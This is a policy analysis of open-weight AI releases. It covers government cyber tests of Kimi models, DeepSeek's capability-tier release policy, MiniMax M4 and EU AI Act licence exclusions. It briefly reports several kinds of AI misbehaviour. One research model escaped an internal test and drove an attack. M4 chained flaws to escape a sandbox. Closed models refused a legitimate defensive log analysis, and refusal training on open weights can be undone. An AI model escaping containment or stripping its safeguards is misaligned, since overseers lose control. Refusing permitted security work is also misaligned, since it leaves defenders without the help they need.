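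None of this has stopped a leading developer from releasing model weights. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence less than three weeks after Bloomberg reported TeamT5's findings. In late September, Lee wrote that nobody had yet taken concrete countermeasures against the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks. The firmest response in the Zhuhai case came from OpenAI, a closed developer. Its systems refused requests that broke its rules, and it disabled an account it linked to the hacker.

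Hackers may also prefer cheaper models that are already published, which would stay available even if developers ended open releases. TeamT5 found Kimi K3 more capable than DeepSeek's models but too expensive for hackers to use widely, according to CybersecAsia. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

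### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

The third condition, that the attacker needed the open model, depends on how capable open models are. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, between its launch and the release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

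ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

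In the other test, called The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

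The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted after release. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that monitoring and account bans only work if the developer controls access.

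Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the institutes released their assessment. Other open models soon overtook K3, including GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in August. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave the results of three harder simulations. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of them, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Neither model could break into the best-secured network, although GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

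An attacker with little skill could therefore do more with an open model in December than in July. Moonshot could reply that stronger closed models were already on sale. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But a closed provider can refuse a request or ban the customer, which weakens this reply. The best open model may be the strongest one available to an attacker who cannot get past those controls.

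### Which harms would move Beijing

The Chinese government has the most power over the leading releasers, so its reaction matters more than public opinion elsewhere. Webster considers attacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger than domestic dissent, and focuses mainly on criminals and on adversaries other than the United States. Either group might use an open-weight Chinese model to attack important Chinese systems.

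Webster also argues that if people around the world blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China could face recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic, whether or not they were fair. This damage to China's reputation would depend on the model's name becoming public, but not on proof that the attacker needed the model.

By this reasoning, the largest documented misuse is unlikely to change Beijing's mind, because the hackers TeamT5 reported on are affiliated with the Chinese state and attack targets abroad. The Zhuhai case is closer to what Webster describes, because the agent searched for vulnerable servers in China. It found 25,209 Chinese servers running a particular program and sampled about 100, of which three had vulnerable versions. The agent failed to break into any of them because their forms required a login. Even if it had succeeded, Chinese police could have pursued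 a hacker in Zhuhai without restricting DeepSeek.

Webster sees reasons for restraint even after a serious attack. China was already very vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, so a new model may change the kind of danger it faces more than the degree. It is hard to say which new ability would alarm officials.

### How an incident could lead to closure

An emergency order would be the fastest way to end open releases, because Beijing could suspend automatic export licences on suspicion, without the evidence a court would need.

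Hosting sites could act even faster by removing a model, but this would achieve less because other people's copies survive. In August 2024 the American company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from Hugging Face, but other users kept a copy available on the same site. Banning all of a developer's future models would hurt the developer more, by cutting off its main channel to foreign users.

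Liability would take longer. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks calls it "untenable" that nobody bears responsibility for harm from hosting or publishing open weights, but accepts that the most sophisticated attackers would move to platforms outside US jurisdiction if the United States made hosts liable. Victims would also have to show that the model contributed to their losses, which is hard when nobody can identify which model was used. American courts can reach Hugging Face and Amazon more easily than Moonshot, so liability would probably work by making hosts refuse risky models.

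Moonshot has already limited an open model's capabilities without a disaster prompting it to. It removed security-related data from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, the released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the data. Maier points out that 81.0% is still a high score, and well above K3's. If someone used K3.1 Pro in a major attack, Moonshot would find it hard to argue that removing more data was enough. It might then hold back its next flagship while continuing to publish smaller models.

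### Precedents from hacking tools and printed guns

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals across England. The harm was widely known, investigators could identify the tool, and WannaCry could hardly have spread as it did without EternalBlue. In November, the White House published rules on when agencies should tell manufacturers about flaws they discover. The rules did not ban the publication of exploit code, and security researchers continued to publish it, including new versions of EternalBlue.

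The US government acted much faster against 3D-printed guns, although nobody had been hurt. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to take them down, citing export rules. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. The government later amended the rule that exempts published technology from export control so that it explicitly excludes gun files.

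The difference is probably that officials could stop Defense Distributed, a known company that might publish more, but not the Shadow Brokers, who were anonymous and had already released the tools. Moonshot and DeepSeek are also known companies with another model on the way. Washington's order against Fable followed a demonstration by researchers, so a convincing laboratory demonstration, such as the one Webster considers, in which a model helps with a pathogen, could lead to an order before any disaster occurred.

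### What security teams would lose

After an incident, some security specialists would probably argue against ending open releases. Moonshot says that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The best example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's response to an attack it disclosed in July 2026. Its response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous agent. The team first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts.

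OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own unreleased research models was the main driver of the attack. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses the episode to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer. Ordinary criminals and militants also use closed models. Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria have planned attacks using mostly closed AI, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

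These cases weaken the claim that closing the leading open models would prevent a disaster, but they are a weaker argument for publishing the next flagship. OpenAI's model escaped from an internal test with reduced safeguards, so the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about the risks of ordinary hosted access. Closed providers could also give approved security teams versions that refuse less, as Anthropic does with Mythos. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, so security teams could keep using it for similar work even if Z.ai never published another model.

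## Safety policies that withhold weights above a capability threshold

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it tests each new model before release and may keep the weights of the most capable ones private, even if no one has been harmed. DeepSeek compares each new model with those that other companies have already released, so the limit on what a published model may be able to do moves whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

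### How DeepSeek decides

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control (including a model that copies or improves itself). According to 程茜's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek asks in each area whether the model has a dangerous ability, whether it tends to use it, and whether safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

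DeepSeek approves API access and weight downloads separately. 刘 reports that DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish in all four areas without its filters, since these do not come with the weights. For models that match or beat the best open ones, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't switch this safeguard off, although they could try to train the missing skills back in.

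The test results place a model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a staged release considered, committee approval |
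| L3 | equal to or above leading closed models | red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

TechNode notes that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each risk area and ignores a model's overall benchmark rank. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking, and one L3 rating triggers the strictest condition. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 魏宇凡's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Switching versions or removing the ability would still let it publish something.

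An ethics committee must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. But DeepSeek's own staff make the final decision, and some of them work on the products that a refusal would hold back.

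### What a relative threshold does

Suppose developers A and B publish weights, developer C sells a closed model, and all three developers' models take the same hacking test, scored out of 100. A, which follows DeepSeek's policy, has just trained a model that scores 60. B's best published model scores 50, and C's closed model scores 70. The table shows how the tier of A's new model depends on what B and C do.

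| Situation | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | A's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 70 | 60 | L2 |
| B publishes a stronger model first | 65 | 70 | 60 | L1 |
| A and B stop publishing while C improves | 50 | 90 | 60 | L2 |
| A trains a much stronger model during that halt | 50 | 90 | 85 | L2 |
| C stands still and A overtakes it | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |

B's release moves A's model from L2 to L1 even though the model has not changed. A no longer needs its committee's approval, which is somewhat reasonable, because an attacker who wanted a model that scores 60 could already download one that scores 65. But the best hacking ability available to anyone with a computer has risen from 50 to 65, and A's policy did nothing to slow that rise.

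If A and B both stop publishing, the open-weight score stays at 50. Every later model that scores 50 or more then needs special approval, even if it is far behind the models C sells to the public. The halt lasts only as long as every developer keeps to it. If B publishes a model that scores 80, A can publish any model that scores below 80 after an ordinary assessment.

An L1 model can never extend the open frontier in a risk area, because L1 means a stronger model is already public. DeepSeek's committee would therefore have to approve every advance DeepSeek made, but would have no say over advances by Moonshot or MiniMax. If those companies publish first, DeepSeek can follow with little extra scrutiny. This resembles the competitive pressure that keeps companies open for commercial reasons, except that a rival's release also removes a safety check.

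A series of small improvements raises a similar problem. A committee might approve a model that scores 52 because it adds little to one that scores 50, and later approve models that score 54 and 56 for the same reason. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. 程茜 reports that its assessors must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution a model makes to the risk of each kind of harm. It is not known how much importance the committee will give the cumulative figure.

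### Absolute risk and the choice of rivals

A relative threshold limits danger well only if the models already available are safe enough. They may not be for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes take over a small simulated company network. DeepSeek could now rate V4.1-Pro L1 for cyberattacks if it was even slightly worse at them than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The red-line analysis, the part of the policy that assesses danger in absolute terms, is compulsory only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek has promised not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, but it examines L1 models less rigorously.

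The opposite error is also possible. In a risk area where every model is weak, the best open model might pose hardly any danger, but DeepSeek would still have to put any model that matched it through the L2 procedure. That would cause some delay but little harm.

Price also affects how useful a model is to an attacker, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper than GLM-5.2 in the UK institute's hacking tests. A cheap model slightly weaker than the best open one would be classed as L1, yet criminals might use it far more. According to 刘, DeepSeek acknowledges that risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and where people deploy it. The tiers themselves, however, compare abilities.

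Whether a model is L2 or L3 depends on which closed models DeepSeek compares it with. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about level with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking but behind GPT-6 Astra. If it were DeepSeek's model, it would probably be L3 for cyberattacks when compared with Mythos 5 and L2 when compared with GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, which might be a reason to leave it out of the comparison.

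The policy could become more restrictive if closed developers grow more cautious. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If American companies slow down and DeepSeek does not, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3. Conversely, each stronger closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish.

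### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits to decide whether a safety margin is large enough, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree. It only has to record the margin internally and, as ChinaTechNews points out, has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses for the strongest models. Outsiders would therefore know that DeepSeek thought an L3 model safe to publish, but not how close the decision was.

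DeepSeek has promised a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model it releases. According to 程茜, the card will confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, list the risk areas, summarise the results and any external tests, and give the reasons for the release decision. Other laboratories can repeat many tests on published weights, so they would soon disprove an implausible claim about an open model's abilities, but they would find it much harder to check a decision to withhold a model.

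DeepSeek has already paid for one outside assessment. Concordia AI published its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November, more than two months after DeepSeek began sending API requests for V4-Pro to a newer model. An evaluation that late is still useful for research, but one meant to inform an open release has to come before the weights are uploaded. Concordia also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories, so the two probably share assumptions about what to test.

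DeepSeek intends its licence and acceptable-use terms to cover the harms in the policy, but its usual MIT licence allows almost any use, and it is unclear how DeepSeek will resolve this. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, for unconfirmed reasons. Four days later, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) still described the policy as one that DeepSeek had adopted.

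### MiniMax's M4 and the other Chinese developers

MiniMax announced a restricted release on the same day as DeepSeek's policy. Its new flagship, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token, and MiniMax says it is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reports that the weights will follow in a few weeks. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, MiniMax wants to complete internal and third-party safety evaluations first, and until then customers can use the model only through MiniMax's own services.

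During tests and reinforcement learning, MiniMax found that M4 could discover serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software and combine several flaws to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. The model could also attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defences. Ma also says M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, but CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes the code-breaking to a separate model called MIM, which MiniMax has kept internal and lets only vetted researchers use.

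MiniMax reduced some of M4's hacking abilities in the general version and will offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. This combines the delayed, reduced and regional forms of closure described earlier. It is regional because a security team in Germany or Brazil, for example, would not get the fuller version. How MiniMax reduced the abilities is unconfirmed. If it only trained M4 to refuse hacking requests, users with the weights could probably undo that with little data and computing power. Restoring skills that the model never learned would take more of both.

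The wait also benefits MiniMax commercially, because it is the only seller of M4 until it releases the weights. It charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, less than Alibaba charges foreign customers for Qwen4-Max, so it does not seem to be using the wait to charge high prices. If MiniMax publishes the outside evaluators' findings along with the weights, caution will be the more convincing explanation for the delay.

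Once M4's weights are public, they could raise DeepSeek's L1 ceiling in any area where M4 beats Kimi K3.1 Pro. M4's reduced hacking skills would limit this effect for cyberattacks if DeepSeek compares its own models with the downloadable version of M4.

Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new safety restrictions as well. Alibaba and Moonshot had already cut hacking-related data from the training of their newest flagships. The details of Tencent's measures are unconfirmed. These steps change what a model can do, whereas DeepSeek's tiers also determine who must approve its release. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability is still close to DeepSeek's L3 test, because a model that stays behind the best closed models does not extend that frontier.

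### Earlier frameworks and what followed

The framework DeepSeek drew on comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Its first version, from July 2025, sorted models into three zones. A developer could deploy a green model as usual, needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for a yellow one, and had to suspend the development or deployment of a red one. The zones depend on the harm a model could cause, so a rival's release does not move a model out of the red zone. None of the leading models the laboratory tested in July 2025 crossed a red line. DeepSeek uses categories from version 2.0 but adds the comparison with rivals to decide how closely to examine a model.

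In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. This second limit is partly relative, because "uniquely" excludes help that an attacker can get elsewhere. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4. It later turned to closed models, then partly returned to open ones in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the framework influenced any of these decisions, and Meta's changing business plans could explain all of them.

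OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, are a better example of how to test weights before publishing them. In July 2025 the company postponed the release for more safety tests. Its researchers then retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might do with the published weights. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" risk threshold. In biology it was at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI published the weights in August.

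This test is stricter than removing filters, because a model without filters may still refuse some requests, and an attacker can train those refusals away. It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek will retrain its models in this way before publishing them.

OpenAI's conclusion also applied only to the models available at the time. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company network by itself. A developer that compared a new model with Kimi K3 could release a model that was much better at hacking than OpenAI's open-weight models and still find that it added little to what was already available.

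### Which releases developers have held back

The table lists releases that developers have delayed or limited, with safety as the stated reason in every case except Qwen4-Max.

| Model | What the developer did | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | postponed the release for extra tests | published after about four weeks |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | held back the weights because of hacking ability | published after 14 days |
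| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | removed security data from training | published |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | promised the weights after safety work | unpublished as of 5 December |
| M4 (MiniMax) | reduced hacking abilities, promised the weights after evaluations | promised within weeks |
| MIM (MiniMax) | limited access to vetted researchers | withheld |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | removed data on attack skills, gave no safety reason for closing | withheld |

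In every concluded case, developers that promised to release a general model's weights did so within about a month. MIM is the clearest example of a leading Chinese developer withholding a model for safety, but it was not a general flagship that users expected to download. No publicly known model has yet failed DeepSeek's new test, which the company had published only days earlier.

### A brake or a way to keep publishing

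DeepSeek has given a named committee the power to refuse a release, and the committee must review every DeepSeek model that extends the open frontier in one of the four areas. DeepSeek could have promised less if it only wanted favourable publicity. The L3 condition could also become hard to meet for cyberattacks, where open models are already close to some of the strongest closed ones.

There is a stronger case that DeepSeek mainly wants to keep publishing. It has reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, and its policy lets assessors count the benefits of openness, such as tools that defenders can run on their own machines. The company's committee consists mostly or entirely of insiders and may never have to publish its hardest judgements. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma, of the state newspaper Global Times, that the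 new rules are "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds". The newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as both open and responsible, but what the companies have published so far fits Liu's description.

A documented safety procedure may also help keep releases going. Webster points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". If DeepSeek can show officials that it examined a model and found a safety margin, they have less reason to block the release. But the same records could also make it easier for officials to block it, since they could ask to see the records and disagree with DeepSeek's assessment.

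DeepSeek will therefore probably publish V4.1-Pro's weights, perhaps some weeks after it launches the hosted service and with weaker hacking ability. It is most likely to withhold the weights entirely if the model matches the best closed models at cyberattacks and DeepSeek cannot remove that ability without making the model much worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for. The promise of a model card also covers hosted releases, so if DeepSeek offers V4.1-Pro only through its API, the card should show whether the company is withholding the weights for safety.

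## Withholding open weights from the European Union

A developer can publish its weights but refuse to license them in some parts of the world. Meta did this to the European Union with the Llama models that process images, and Tencent did it with many of its Hunyuan models. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act, the most obvious explanation, led to these exclusions. Meta's stated reason fits privacy law at least as well as it fits the Act, and Tencent dropped the exclusion from its Hy3 model less than a month before 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers under the Act.

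### What the AI Act requires of open models

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. If a developer posts such a model for download in the EU, the developer becomes the provider, not the site that hosts the files. This applies even if the download is free and the developer is based outside the EU.

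Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The table follows the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office | exempt | required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | exempt | required |
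| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | exempt | required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | required | required |
| Public summary of the training content | required | required |
| Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | not required | required |

The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit reported for China's draft catalogue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

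By the rule of thumb used earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion training tokens, and Moonshot probably used more. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which has far fewer active parameters, would need about 104 trillion, so DeepSeek may have to provide only the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Both estimates are rough because reinforcement learning also counts towards the total.

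The exemption depends on the licence too. Anyone must be able to use, modify and pass on the model without paying, and the Commission rules out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's for Kimi K3 both require one from large hosts, so neither seems to qualify. Z.ai has a better case with GLM-5.3, because the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions and Z.ai asks very large hosts for a security review. A developer that still has the exemption will therefore usually lose it if it starts charging hosts for published weights.

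Above the threshold, some duties are harder to meet for a developer that publishes weights. It has to track serious incidents, for example, but it can't see requests from people who run the model themselves. Closing the model would make tracking easier, but a model sold through an API in Europe has the same duties. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model a company never releases may fall under the Act.

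### Enforcement dates and the code of practice

The duties arrived in stages:

- 2 August 2025: they began to apply to newly released models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission had proposed changes to data-protection law in the same package, and that those were still under negotiation in August.

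Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a start-up with turnover below €500 million is €15 million. A company risks a fine merely by refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A recall would have little effect on open weights that people had already downloaded. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used any of these powers against an open-weight developer.

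Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that don't have to explain their own measures and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code, according to Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026).

A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang Ying, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Meta but none of the Chinese model developers. Their absence is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek or Moonshot will meet the duties in the table, which that code doesn't cover.

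### Meta's exclusion of multimodal Llama models

In 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which can process images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* took this to mean privacy law. In June of that year, Meta had paused plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to wait.

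Meta added an EU exclusion to the terms for Llama 3.2 and kept it afterwards. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Every Llama 4 model Meta published was multimodal, so the clause covered the whole release.

*European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models*, an article in the Dutch outlet IO+, names the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements as the likely motive. That is an inference, and Meta's other releases don't fit it well. In 2024 Meta licensed Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model that took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, to Europeans without an exclusion clause. It then excluded them from an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that could read images. If Meta had mainly feared the systemic-risk rules, it would have had more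 reason to hold back the larger text model.

Meta now also does some of what the Act requires. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta placed on the EU market on 8 April 2026.

### Tencent's exclusion and its reversal

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent's licences for its 3D generator Hunyuan3D 2.0 and its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 exclude the same places.

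Tencent's reason is unconfirmed. The AI Act cannot fully explain the exclusion, because it also covers the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU. The Act's systemic-risk rules explain even less, since Tencent also excluded Europeans from HY-MT1.5-7B, a small translation model. That model would need roughly 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

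Copyright is a plausible motive for withholding the image and video models. The Act requires developers to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining and to publish a summary of their training data, which could help artists work out whether a developer used their work. Open-source models are not exempt from either duty. But neither Meta nor Tencent is known to have given copyright as its reason.

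In April 2026 Tencent published a preview of Hy3, a language model with 295 billion parameters, under its own licence, which had geographical restrictions. On 6 July it released the full version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions. The restrictions had hindered adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. A user in the EU thanked Tencent on its Hugging Face page for "listening to the feedback".

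The change may also have reduced Tencent's duties, because under Apache 2.0 Hy3 probably qualifies for the open-source exemption. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, but Hy3 would need about 79 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

Tencent says Hy3 led the usage ranking on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, within a week of launch. Removing the exclusion was probably not the main cause, since Hy3 was free on OpenRouter until 21 July (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*).

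### Which current models exclude Europeans

The table covers the main recent open-weight releases. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Licence | Excludes EU users | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT | no | about 104 trillion |
| Tencent Hy3 | Apache 2.0 | no | about 79 trillion |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | no | – |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | – | about 40 trillion |
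| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | – | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | – | about 18 trillion |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | about 16 trillion |
| MiniMax M4 | weights not yet published | – | about 25 trillion |

The known licence conditions on GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and the earlier Kimi K3 concern a company's size and what it sells, not its location. European companies are using Chinese models. Zhang Ying cites a Financial Times report that businesses from Silicon Valley to Europe had adopted DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5.2 for some tasks, and adds that Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing products. Some of these companies may use the models through an API, so their use does not prove that the licences allow downloads in Europe.

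Constantin lists the Dutch company Nebius among the platforms that serve Muse Spark Open. This suggests that Meta did not keep the clause from Llama 4, although Nebius could have a separate agreement.

### Who loses access

As well as adding a licence clause, Meta disallowed access to the Llama 3.2 multimodal models in the EU, according to a Hugging Face notice that Durner describes in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. But anyone outside the EU could download the files and pass them on.

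Tencent's video model created legal uncertainty for users in the EU. In *Hunyuan License*, a post on the forum of the image-making program ComfyUI, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could use the model at all, publish the videos or sell them. A hobbyist might take the risk, but a bank or hospital with a legal department almost certainly wouldn't. A criminal would use the model without checking the license, so a regional exclusion does very little to prevent misuse.

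Meta's version also puts European developers at a disadvantage. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the excluded models, have staff in its EU office work on it and sell it to European customers. An American start-up could therefore sell a Llama 4 product in Paris that a French competitor had no right to build.

### Who bears the duties instead

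Suppose a company outside the EU builds an open-weight model into a product and sells that product in France. The Commission normally treats the model's original developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider.

Tencent's clause comes close to this because it grants no rights in the EU. Meta's probably doesn't, because Meta expressly lets foreign companies sell products containing its models there. If Meta wanted to avoid the AI Act, its clause was a poor way to do so, though Meta wrote it before the Commission published its interpretation.

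A company that inherits the duties from Tencent would struggle to meet them. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen, and it would also be breaking Tencent's licence. Most companies in that position would pick another model.

Companies that modify a model they are allowed to use have much less to worry about. The Commission counts them as providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and then their duties cover only the modification. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on 36 trillion tokens, a company could train it on almost 12 trillion more before counting as a provider. A company that cannot estimate the original computation has to use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead, which for this model is about 5.3 trillion tokens. A hospital that adapts Kimi to its own records won't come near either threshold,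 but a developer that trained a large model for another long round might.

### Whether regulation drives withholding

Meta has said that it withheld weights from the EU because of European law, so the law has clearly caused some withholding. But Meta complained about unpredictability in general, and the only other large developer known to have excluded the EU has since released a much stronger model without the exclusion. Developers have not rushed to add similar exclusions since the Commission gained its powers.

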